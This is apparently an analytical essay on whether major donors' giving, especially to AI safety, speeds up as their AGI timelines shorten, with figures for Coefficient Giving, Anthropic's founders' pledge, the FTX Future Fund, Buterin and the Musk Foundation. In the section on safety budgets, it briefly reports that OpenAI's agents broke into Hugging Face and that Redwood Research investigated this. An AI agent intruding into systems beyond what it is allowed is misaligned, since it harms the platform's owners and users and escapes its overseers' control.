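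AI progress is not among the reasons given for November's $3.5 billion, the largest of these commitments. Reid, who signed that announcement alone, wrote that the increase came "primarily" from Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to spend faster, which had been the third reason in July. He may give AI less weight than Berger does, or he may have left it out as a minor point, since he also wrote that the reasoning was largely the same as in July. The announcement came twenty days after the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts, but it contains no sign that this influenced the decision.

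### AI safety grants in 2025 and 2026

The adviser's first reason for giving more to AI safety was shorter timelines. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote in September 2026 that many experts now thought transformative AI might arrive within the next few years, and that her own timelines had shortened too. She cited rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of AI companies, and her own daily use of AI. Her second reason for giving more was the expected wave of new donors.

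The increase was faster than the staff had planned. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some teams would be helping to start new organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. By September, the adviser was on track to commit nearly three times as much as in 2025. In August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

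The staff also changed how they work, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, they approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. By comparison, a round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes at least half a year. Their largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

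A separate team at the adviser, led by longtime grantmaker Claire Zabel, plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years. The other AI teams plan for a range of arrival dates, and the head of the AI work thought most of it was worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off.

Some of the money will take years to reach its recipients. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three years, and Redwood Research, which works on technical safety, will get more than $70 million over two. The expected $1 billion is therefore a total of commitments, and payments in 2026 may be considerably lower.

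The adviser says its main constraint is now staff time. If that is right, neither an even shorter forecast nor a bigger budget from Moskovitz and Tuna would speed up the grants much until it hired more people.

### Whether the donors wanted to go faster

In 2026, a critic on an online forum argued that Open Philanthropy gave slowly mainly because Moskovitz did not want to spend the money faster. The critic wrote that if he did, the staff could lower their bar for grants or give more to GiveWell, which had room for much more funding.

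Coefficient Giving's account is nearly the opposite. It wrote in December 2025 that Good Ventures wanted to spend faster, and in July 2026 that Good Ventures had "long preferred" to. It added in July that the prospect of more funding had led its staff to defer more to this preference, which implies that the staff had been holding the donors back.

Some earlier evidence supports this account. The areas that Good Ventures left in 2024 made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and the foundation said in *An update from Good Ventures* that it generally planned to keep increasing its giving elsewhere. In March 2025, Berger called it an open question whether his staff should advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster as AI timelines shortened. He thought the answer depended heavily on whether they could find enough good grants to absorb the money quickly.

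But the critic was right that the couple had the final say. They could have told Open Philanthropy to lower its bar for grants in any year, and until 2026 they apparently didn't insist. Both accounts may be true if Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to give faster, but not if it meant funding grants their advisers thought were worse. In July, after the advisers had come to agree, they did both things the critic had suggested.

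### The three tests

The 2025 pace fails LEVEL. If the couple gave away about 4% a year and earned a 7% return, they would never run out of money, yet Moskovitz was calling himself "pretty much a short timelines person" at the time. The 2026 pace comes closer. It would exhaust $21 billion between 2036 and 2045, but the range Moskovitz gave Tim Ferriss in 2023 ended around 2033.

The commitments for 2027 could close most of that gap. If half of the malaria money is paid out that year, GiveWell's recommendations will receive $2.5 billion, and AI safety grants at the 2026 level would bring the total to at least $3.5 billion. At that rate, $21 billion would last between six and eight years. If the fortune has doubled since Forbes estimated it, it would last between 12 and 26 years. How long the money lasts therefore depends mostly on what the couple now own, which outsiders don't know.

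The evidence that the couple have sped up their giving is stronger for AI safety than for the total. Their overall giving through the adviser was just under 5% of their assets in 2024. For $2 billion to be the same share in 2026, their fortune would have to be about $42 billion, which is possible if their investments have done extremely well. AI safety commitments were about 1.2% of assets in 2024, and $1 billion would be the same share in 2026 only if the fortune were more than $80 billion. Even if other donors have supplied some of the money, the couple have almost certainly sped up their giving to AI safety, about two years after Moskovitz first said that his timelines had shortened.

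The adviser names shorter timelines as the first cause of the rise in AI safety grants, and Moskovitz gave the same reason for this part of the budget in 2023. Among the recent explanations for global health spending, only the July announcement mentions AI progress as a cause. Because it does so on behalf of "us and Good Ventures", it is the nearest thing to a statement by the couple that AI is a reason to spend their health money sooner. The $3.5 billion that followed is more than three times what the adviser expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Neither the couple nor their advisers have publicly tied it to a forecast of AGI.

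## Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

Moskovitz and Tuna invested in Anthropic, as did Tallinn. Outsiders can't accurately measure how fast Moskovitz and Tuna give their money away without knowing what the couple own. Owning shares in an AI company also complicates any comparison of a donor's giving with their forecasts. When AI improves faster than expected, the donor may forecast an earlier date for AGI, and their shares may also rise. If the donor then gives more, the cause could be the new forecast, the extra money or both.

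Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of AI shares and gives away a fixed 5% of their value every January. The first gift is $50 million, which leaves $950 million. That year, AI advances quickly, the donor's median date for AGI moves from 2040 to 2030, and the shares triple.

| | First January | Next January, if shares triple | Next January, if shares fall by two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AGI date | 2040 | 2030 | 2030 |
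| Assets | $1 billion | $2.85 billion | $317 million |
| Giving | $50 million | $142.5 million | $15.8 million |
| Pace | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The donor's giving nearly triples just after their AGI forecast moves ten years earlier, but it would have grown as much if the forecast had stayed at 2040, because the shares rose. If the shares had fallen, the donor would have seemed to lose interest as AGI came closer.

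Dividing by assets solves the problem only if the asset figure is current. An outsider who still thought the donor had $1 billion would calculate a pace of 14% a year and, assuming no investment returns, an implied horizon of seven years instead of twenty.

An AI company's share price can realistically triple in under a year. The investor GIC (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported $965 billion in May, and the stock market listing in November valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Some of that increase was cash from new investors, but the price of a single share still roughly tripled in nine months. Over the same period, many forecasters shortened their AGI timelines. When Meta's share price fell in 2022, it was possible to separate the effect of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth on their giving from the effect of their AGI forecasts, but this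 will seldom be possible for donors who hold mainly AI shares.

### What the donors own

Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and sat on its board. In May 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also took part, according to MergerLinks (2021).

Jaan Tallinn gave his reasons for investing in AI companies in a 2023 interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said. He hoped that investors who worried about AI could steer companies towards safety. He had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start. He liked the idea of a company focused on safety, but called it "proliferation" because another competitor could speed up the race. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher at Open Philanthropy,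 instead of taking one himself.

By the time of the interview, Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. Anthropic and other companies he had funded had not signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. In April 2026 he told Hsu that each stakeholder had less say at Anthropic as its board grew, and that he had played no direct part in its decision to hold back the Mythos model.

He has another reason for owning the shares that doesn't depend on influencing the company. In an online discussion before Anthropic's listing, he described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". His giving should then rise with the value of AI companies, even if his AGI timelines stay the same.

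Tallinn also said in that discussion that difficulty selling his assets, along with cryptocurrency prices, had limited his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He added that about half of his philanthropy did not appear on the fund's list. If so, his slow pace may partly reflect what he could sell, and the fund's totals understate his giving. His Anthropic stake seems to have no reliable public valuation.

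Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to a spokesperson's statement reported by KQED. The reported statement gives no amount. Longterm Wiki says they moved only part of the stake, worth $500 million, in November 2025. Its estimate of $4.8–14.9 billion for the whole stake is doubtful because it assumes Anthropic was worth $595 billion at a funding round that GIC announced at a $380 billion valuation.

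If the nonprofit received $500 million of shares and kept them, those shares were probably worth at least $1.5 billion when Anthropic listed. Adding that to the $21 billion Forbes estimate would lower the couple's 2026 giving pace only from 9.5% to 8.9%. If the couple also kept several billion dollars of shares outside the nonprofit, the pace could fall much further.

FTX, Bankman-Fried's exchange, invested $500 million in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, its Anthropic shares sold for $884 million in 2024, and the money went towards repaying customers (Fortune, 2025). None of the gain went to AI safety. SpaceX owns Musk's AI company, xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), so his wealth also depends on AI.

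### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders could become larger donors than any of these. They are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish.

In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. By powerful AI it meant, among other things, systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, which is at least as demanding as AGI. The other founders may not all share the company's forecast.

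Amodei set out the giving pledge in an essay in January 2026, and Anthropic repeated it in the filing for its stock market listing. According to the filing, the founders "have each pledged to dedicate 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The pledge therefore covers their Anthropic shares, but not necessarily anything else they own.

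According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. The founders can use private foundations or donor-advised funds, so one of them could fulfil the pledge by moving shares into a fund before any working charity had received money.

The founders' promise is still 80%, but its dollar value has changed a great deal. They held about 1.69 billion shares before the listing, and 80% of that is about 1.35 billion shares.

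| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October, using the last private price | about $59 | $79 billion |
| 18 November, listing price | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| 19 November, first day's close | $97.17 | $131 billion |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 | $118 billion |

The value of the pledge rose by about $52 billion in less than four weeks, although the founders pledged no more shares. That increase is about 26 times what Coefficient Giving expects to give away in 2026.

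The listing will eventually make the shares easy to sell, but the founders are first subject to a lock-up, a period in which insiders agree not to sell. Theirs lasts up to 365 days from 18 November 2026. It can end earlier, after the company reports its third-quarter 2027 results, and some of their shares may become available after about 180 days. Most other holders must wait up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027.

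Anthropic expects powerful AI to arrive before the founders' lock-up ends. The AI Futures Project also expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, so by either forecast much of the founders' wealth could be unavailable until AI had already changed drastically. The founders could have agreed to the lock-up without doubting these forecasts, because a company that wants to sell $81 billion of shares has to reassure buyers that insiders won't sell straight away. They could also still give away cash or borrow against what they own.

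The founders could carry out the whole pledge as soon as the lock-up ends and still keep their voting control. Together they hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and a founder can help direct those votes while keeping only 2% of their ordinary shares from the time of the listing. A separate trust can appoint most of the board.

To give away $112 billion in the five years after November 2027, they would have to pay out about $22 billion a year, not counting any investment returns. For comparison, Berger puts the Gates Foundation at roughly $8–10 billion a year.

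Canelakes reports no payment under the pledge so far. KQED mentions that at least one founder planned to donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children, according to the US Treasury secretary. Anthropic itself has made several commitments, which don't count towards its founders' promise:

- $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs.
- $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits to help them use AI.
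- $50 million, through 2027, for charities in the San Francisco area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter and two other recipients.
- $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes counts this as policy spending, not charity.

Anthropic also gave 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, to a new Public Benefit Fund, which has no announced timetable for spending. About half of Anthropic's employees have joined a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that, at a price of $95 per share, employees had pledged $23 billion of shares and the company would add another $53 billion in matches.

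In the January essay, Amodei argued that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to address its economic effects, and he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He has not explained the pledge by saying that money must be spent before AGI. Wealth concentration might become a more pressing worry after AGI, when AI companies could be worth far more, so a founder who shares this worry and expects AGI soon could still reasonably plan to give most of the money later.

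### From $370 billion to $40 billion a year

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who heads public goods work at the payments company Stripe, estimated how much new philanthropic money the AI boom could create. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, she counted about $370 billion in philanthropic assets held by the OpenAI Foundation and by Anthropic's founders and staff. A 10% annual payout would be $37 billion.

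Berger gave Smith a figure of about $40 billion a year, based on Ransohoff's model and its 10% payout, so the two figures are essentially one estimate. In a July discussion published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he said 10% was "not a crazy assumption" but warned that the assets depended on the value of two volatile companies and that the early years were especially hard to predict.

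The political theorist Rob Reich, who spoke alongside him, noted that in earlier waves of new wealth, rich people tended to give only about 1–1.5% a year. The table shows yearly giving at different payout rates if valuations halve, stay the same or double.

| Philanthropic assets | 1.5% payout | 5% payout | 10% payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $185 billion | $2.8 billion | $9.3 billion | $18.5 billion |
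| $370 billion | $5.6 billion | $18.5 billion | $37 billion |
| $740 billion | $11.1 billion | $37 billion | $74 billion |

Ransohoff thought annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors also paid out faster. That would mean paying out about 13.5% of $740 billion. But Berger suspects that the OpenAI Foundation, which holds roughly half the assets, will become a private foundation with a 5% minimum payout. If it paid only the minimum and everyone else paid 10%, the total would be about $28 billion without the doubling in valuations.

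Donor-advised funds add to the doubt about how quickly this money will be given away. Their average payout is high, but Reich pointed out that the industry doesn't publish figures for each account, so a few very active accounts could mask many idle ones. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, added that a substantial part of the payouts goes from one such fund to another. Donors get their tax deduction when they put money in, so they have little financial reason to give it away quickly afterwards. The head of Daffy, which provides these funds to Anthropic employees, told the Associated Press that he expected the younger generation to give more quickly, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

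Reich also argued that the new donors should give quickly. If AGI brings abundance within ten or twenty years, he said, fewer causes may need charity after that, so people who believe this should spend much more each year before it happens. He said that if the new Anthropic rich had "the courage of their convictions", they would move the money quickly and not leave it in donor-advised funds.

The $40 billion figure rests on the optimistic assumption that donors give away 10% a year. A donor who gives away 10% of what remains each year still has 73% of the money after three years, before counting any returns. Dickens's method would suggest a much faster pace for someone who expects AGI in about three years and thinks money will be useless afterwards.

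The totals also don't show how much will go to AI safety. A writer on an online forum guessed that about 7% of Anthropic's value, or roughly $100 billion at the listing valuation, would eventually fund AI safety work that the writer considered good. The writer described the inputs as quick guesses. A commenter on the same forum was more pessimistic and expected most donors from Anthropic to fund inoffensive research that AI companies were already doing, rather than efforts to pause AI.

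### Mission hedging

Donors who want to reduce the risks of AI might own AI shares partly as a mission hedge, an asset that gains value when the problem they want to solve gets worse, and not just for the expected return. They would have more money to give if AI advanced dangerously fast, and less if it stalled. Tallinn has made this argument for his own policy, writing that how much he gives depends on his net worth and that his philanthropy is more needed "in the worlds where AI progresses faster".

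Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a dollar for AI safety does three units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. A donor can hold either an ordinary fund, worth $1 billion in both cases, or AI shares with the same expected value.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done per dollar | 3 units | 1 unit | |
| Ordinary fund | $1 billion | $1 billion | 2.0 billion units |
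| AI shares | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion | 2.6 billion units |

The AI shares do 30% more good without making the donor richer on average, because more of the money arrives when it is most useful.

But in this example the hedge works only if the donor can spend at least three-quarters of the $1.6 billion before AGI. If progress is so fast that the donor can spend only half, the expected good from the AI shares falls to 1.4 billion units, well below that of the ordinary fund. Tallinn called illiquidity "a big constraint" and wrote that with very short timelines his policy of investing in startups and giving away the proceeds "does not work too well". He invested in Anthropic in 2021, and if the usual lock-up applies to him, he may be unable to sell many of his shares on the stock market until the spring of 2027.

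The delay matters less to donors who expect money to stay useful during an intelligence explosion, a possibility that MacAskill and Davidson discussed. The forum writer who made the 7% estimate thought donors could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars at that stage on computing power for safety research. The writer conceded that donors might not be able to buy computing power then, or to use it well.

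The hedge also works less well if other donors own the same shares. When AI shares rise sharply, all of these donors have more to give and the best projects get funded, so an extra dollar does less good. If that lowered the value of a dollar under fast progress from three units to one, the AI shares would do no more good than the ordinary fund. The forum writer used a similar argument to conclude that AI safety donors hold far too much Anthropic stock and should sell most of it as soon as they can. The writer thinks they could get similar returns elsewhere and that their money might be more valuable if Anthropic failed.

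Anthropic's shares are also an imperfect measure of AI risk. On 23 November they fell 1.4% while the Nasdaq index rose about 6% on news about Nvidia's chief executive. If a less careful rival overtook Anthropic, the risk might increase just as the shares lost value. A fund that held shares in many AI and chip companies would avoid this problem, though not the problem of timing.

A more basic objection is that buying the shares may make the problem worse. Tallinn replied that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found equivalent funding without him, perhaps on better terms. He allowed that safety-minded investors might have helped it recruit its first staff, but wasn't sure. His argument is most convincing for small stakes in later rounds, when many investors were competing to get in, and less so for the 2021 round, which he led.

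### Safety budgets that depend on AI share prices

TNW argues that if AI shareholders fund AI safety, a crash in AI shares would shrink the budget for auditing AI just as the case for auditing it grew stronger. TNW's example is Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Redwood had received a grant of more than $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. That money came mostly from a Facebook fortune, but the next wave of donations is expected to come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that groups like Redwood examine.

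How much a crash in AI companies' shares harms safety work depends on its cause. If AI stops improving, there may be less to audit, and mission hedging is working as intended, since donors have less money when less is needed. If the cause is high interest rates or a price war, AI systems are as dangerous as before and their makers have more reason to cut corners. Donors can protect grantees from a temporary crash by paying for several years in advance, but this is harder for donors who can't yet sell their shares.

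Dependence could also affect what donors are willing to fund, because a donor with billions of dollars in Anthropic would lose money if a campaign to halt AI development succeeded. The personal ties are also close. Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder who now works at Anthropic, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and reportedly advised Moskovitz to invest in the company.

Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and does not have the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He defended philanthropic funding of oversight by arguing that governments move too slowly and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. These are good reasons for someone outside the companies to fund oversight, but the funding still depends on the companies' share prices. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic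 executives, and it may find it harder to stay independent as their money arrives.

Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer of their stake addresses part of the criticism, because they can no longer profit personally from those shares and so have less reason to protect Anthropic. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, its future grants will shrink whenever Anthropic's share price falls.

Some employees have tried to guard against the same conflict. One who joined Anthropic in 2021 wrote down beforehand what would make them quit, and resolved not to treat their pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. Another considered irrevocably committing all their shares to charity, mainly to show others that they were not biased, but decided that owning the shares did not affect their decisions much. Outsiders cannot check either claim, and they would be equally unable to check a large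 donor's claim that investments had no effect on their grants.

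## The forecasts and giving of Sam Bankman-Fried, Vitalik Buterin and Elon Musk

Owning AI shares is only one reason a donor's giving may not follow their forecast. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund set out to give money away quickly, although the man who ran it thought AGI was probably more than fifty years away. Vitalik Buterin gave hundreds of millions of dollars to an AI safety group in a single month, but timelines seem to have had little to do with it. Elon Musk expects AI to make money meaningless by 2036, but his foundation's giving in 2025 came to about 0.05% of his fortune.

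### Sam Bankman-Fried and the FTX Future Fund

In early 2022, press estimates put Bankman-Fried's fortune at about $24 billion. He had said he would give nearly all of it away, but not by when. He gave mainly through the FTX Foundation, which he mostly funded himself, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. On 28 February the foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaking programme for improving humanity's long-term prospects. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) set out a plan to distribute at least $100 million that year and said that up to $1 billion was possible in principle, depending on how many excellent projects the staff found.

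In the six months to September, the fund committed about $160 million in grants and investments, more than the $144 million Tallinn gave over the five years of his pledge. This was still slow relative to Bankman-Fried's $24 billion fortune. At that rate he would have given away about 1.3% of it a year, and it would have lasted 75 years even with no investment return.

On 23 September 2022, the fund published a three-part AGI forecast and offered prizes for arguments that would change it.

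| Question | Published probability | New probability that would win $500,000 | New probability that would win $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will developers build AGI by 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Will they build it by 2100? | 60% | 30% | no prize |
| If they build it by 2070, will loss of control over it cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential? | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

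The fund defined AGI as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that changed the world as profoundly as such AI would. Entrants who didn't trust the staff to judge the staff's own views fairly could win a smaller award from a separate panel of skilled forecasters.

The probabilities came from Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund. He noted that his colleagues and funders might not share them, and Bankman-Fried seems never to have published his own. Beckstead described AGI as about twice as likely to arrive in any one of the years just ahead as in a year at the end of the century. A straight-line decline of that size that gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2100 also gives almost exactly 20% by 2043. It implies about a 10% chance in the first ten years and a median date of around 2083.

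Funders rarely publish figures like these and say that their spending depends on them. Beckstead wrote that learning the forecast was wrong "would change how we allocate hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". But he was mainly writing about what the fund would support. The staff might have learned that AI was a distraction, that it deserved more of the budget, or that they were working on the wrong part of the problem. He did not say that a shorter timeline would make the fund spend sooner.

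Dickens's method gives a rough idea of how much sooner that might have been. Suppose the fund expected AGI in either twenty years or sixty. With a 20% chance of the earlier date, it would give away about 2.3% of its starting wealth a year. If a winning essay raised that chance to 45%, it would give away 3.2%. On $24 billion, the difference is about $200 million a year, so $500,000 was a small price for a convincing argument. Even the 3.2% rate would have been well below what many people with short timelines now recommend.

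FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and the fund's staff resigned. The contest had been open for seven weeks and had six to go. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes now seemed very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023) later ran a replacement, partly to encourage people who had already started writing to publish their work. It offered a total of $225,000 for six essays, less than a sixth of a single top prize in the original contest.

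Charities that had hired staff or signed leases in expectation of a promised grant had to find another donor quickly or cut back, while many others were also looking. Those that had already received their money could lose some of it, because bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators demand back some of its earlier payments. Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for effective altruism projects, eventually agreed to return almost $27 million. The organisations that had expanded fastest had the most to lose. A donor who wants charities to grow quickly before AGI arrives can reduce this risk by paying in advance, but only if the money really belongs to the donor.

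On paper, the fund passes LEVEL, the test of whether the money would run out near the forecast date. It would run out 75 years after 2022, in 2097, which is not far from Beckstead's implied median. With a 7% return, however, it would never have run out. The calculation also treats the $24 billion as real, but much of it depended on an exchange that had misused its customers' deposits.

The fund didn't last long enough to apply CHANGE, the test of whether giving rises after a forecast shortens. It partly passes REASONS because it gave its AGI forecast as a reason for how it divided its money, but not for how fast it spent it.

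### Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

In 2021, the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent Buterin a huge number of their tokens without being asked. That May he gave many of them away. Fortune (2021) valued his gift of 50 trillion tokens and 500 ether to a Covid relief fund for India at over $1 billion. But the head of the exchange Crypto.com warned that the real dollar amount was probably much lower, because there weren't enough buyers for so many tokens at the current price.

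Buterin gave another large batch to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. The Wikipedia article *Vitalik Buterin* values this gift at $665 million. The institute's tax filings, summarised in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, list $670.5 million in contributions from all donors in 2021, so nearly all of it must have come from him.

The Future of Life Institute lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*, another $150.8 million on investments in 2022. Together, these losses came to about 41% of the contributions it had recorded, leaving roughly $396 million. Some of the 2022 loss may have come from investments the institute bought after selling tokens, so the difficulty of selling the tokens may not explain all of it.

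Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute was unconditional. The institute's *Finances* describes part of it as an endowment that provides "long-term stability", and says Buterin has no formal or informal role in decisions. He had disposed of the tokens almost at once, but charities working on AI would get the money only when the institute chose to spend it. Its five directors, including Tallinn, now make that decision.

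| Year | Institute's total spending | Grants to other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | not known |
| 2021 | $16.1 million | not known |
| 2022 | $379.0 million | $372.7 million |
| 2023 | $16.3 million | $9.9 million |
| 2024 | $17.4 million | about $8.5 million |
| 2025 | $46.2 million | $26.7 million |

The institute's net assets fell from $537 million to less than $12 million in 2022. But at least $162.6 million of its grants apparently went to set up the Lightcone Foundation, a related grantmaker, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*. In its 2022 tax filing, as summarised by Siviq, Lightcone reported spending $10 million and still holding $147.7 million. A large part of the money had therefore moved between organisations without reaching anyone who would use it, so the fall in assets does not show that the institute had decided to spend everything before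 AGI arrived.

Some of the money has since come back to the institute. Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* lists $45.2 million from Lightcone in 2025, almost all of the institute's income that year. If Lightcone gave that amount every year, the $147.7 million it held at the end of 2022 would last a little over three years with no investment return. Its current assets may be quite different, and other related organisations may hold more of Buterin's money. Still, the institute spent over two and a half times as much in 2025 as in 2024, four years after Buterin had finished giving.

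A donor can control how fast a gift is spent by attaching a schedule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, announced two cryptocurrency gifts in the same month, one from Buterin and one from an anonymous donor. MIRI sold the anonymous donor's tokens for $15.6 million. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), it could spend $2.5 million of this in each of the next four years and about $5.6 million in 2025.

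That schedule gave MIRI a predictable income, and the early sale protected it from a fall in the tokens' price. But if MIRI's researchers had come to expect AGI in 2024, they would have needed the donor's permission to spend the last instalment sooner. The Future of Life Institute could adjust its spending whenever its forecasts changed, but it could also spend in ways that Buterin disliked. CoinDesk (2026) reported that he had raised concerns with the institute several times. By then he could not slow the spending or take the money elsewhere.

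Buterin's public comments on AGI timelines are mostly from long after the gift, and none gives a median date:

- In December 2024, Coinlive quoted his definition of AGI as AI that could continue civilisation by itself if every human disappeared. Like Tallinn's idea of self-sustaining AI, this is more demanding than doing all human intellectual work.
- In July 2025, he responded to the "AI 2027" scenario in an essay that Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik’s Response to AI 2027*, reposted with comments. Shanzson, in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, summarised his view as expecting longer timelines than the scenario's.
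- In a debate with a supporter of faster AI development, he said that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four, as Coinlive reported. This is a preference about when AGI should come, so it gives no indication of when he expects it.

Someone who thinks 2027 is too early could expect AGI in 2030 or in 2050. Buterin's definition of AGI also makes a later date more likely than most other donors' definitions do.

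Buterin doesn't seem to have said when he wants to finish giving. His later gifts have been much smaller, and many have gone to other causes. In April 2022, for instance, he sent about $5 million of ether to two funds for Ukraine, according to Fortune (2022).

The 2021 gift can't be used for LEVEL because Buterin has stated neither an AGI date nor an amount he plans to give away. His giving to AI safety peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT and the timeline comments above, so there is no sign that he gave faster as AGI seemed to get closer. He doesn't appear to have cited timelines as a reason for the gift, but he had a practical reason to hurry because the price of the tokens could have collapsed at any time.

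### Elon Musk's predictions

Musk has predicted for years that AI will soon be more intelligent than people. He usually compares AI with the smartest person, or with everyone combined, and does not use a standard definition of AGI.

| Date of statement | Smarter than any one person | Smarter than everyone combined | Money stops mattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | probably 2025 | probably by 2029 | no date |
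| January 2026 | by the end of 2026 or in 2027 | 2030 or 2031 | in 10 to 20 years |
| July 2026 | no date | possibly within five years | within ten years |

Rogelberg (2026) reported the January forecast about money in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years*. The July forecasts come from The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, which was based on a long interview. Between 2024 and 2026, Musk moved his dates for AI intelligence one or two years later. He moved his date for the end of money earlier, from between 2036 and 2046 to 2036 at the latest.

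In the July interview, Musk also said that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, according to the summary in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). His timelines are as short as those of almost any large donor, which gives him an unusually clear reason to spend before 2036.

### What the Musk Foundation pays for

Musk was one of the first large donors to AI safety. In January 2015 he promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which used it to start what it calls the first academic grant programme in the field. The money doesn't seem to have arrived all at once, since ProPublica lists only $2.1 million of contributions to the institute from all donors in 2015 and $12.8 million over the five years to 2019. Musk also helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. The Future of Life Institute now refuses donations from any company that is trying to build AGI, including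 Musk's.

Musk now gives mainly through the Musk Foundation, which The Economist's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026) ranks as the fifth-largest private foundation in the United States. Its website lists AI safety among the causes it supports. Its latest tax filing covers 2025, and *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week* (Tronco, 2026) reports assets of about $16 billion. The foundation has three directors and almost no staff, and Musk reported working for it about an hour a week.

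| Year | Total given | Largest known recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $160 million | not known |
| 2023 | $237 million | not known |
| 2024 | $474 million | $370 million to a nonprofit that runs a school near Musk's companies in Bastrop, Texas |
| 2025 | nearly $400 million | more than $310 million to the same nonprofit |

The 2022 figure comes from a New York Times investigation, which The Nightly reprinted as *Elon Musk Has a Giant Charity. Its Money Stays Close to Home*. Crooks and Liars (2025) quotes the Times for 2023, and Newser's *Musk's $14B Charity Doesn't Have a Very Far Reach* gives the details for 2024.

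None of the recipients that these reports name for 2024 or 2025 works on AI safety. In 2025, besides the school, the foundation gave $20 million to a donor-advised fund that Musk advises, $9.4 million for patient care in Memphis and $5.9 million to an anti-poverty group there. His AI company has its largest data centres in Memphis. Some of the other roughly $55 million that the foundation gave that year could have gone to AI safety. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of the foundation's donations in 2021 and 2022 had in some way benefited Musk's businesses, partners or family.

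The Musk Foundation's giving tripled between 2022 and 2024. The need to catch up with the legal minimum explains this better than faster AI progress does. In 2022 the foundation gave $234 million less than the law required, and at the end of 2024 it was still about $400 million behind, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *马斯克捐了4亿美元，3.1亿进了自家* (2026), which cites The Economist.

A foundation's payments count first towards what it owes from the year before. Almost all of the nearly $400 million this foundation gave in 2025 would therefore have gone towards its 2024 minimum. Its minimum for 2025, five per cent of its assets, was roughly $750 million, and it had until the end of 2026 to pay that. If it gives far more in 2026 than in any earlier year, this deadline will be the most likely cause.

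### Musk's companies as philanthropy

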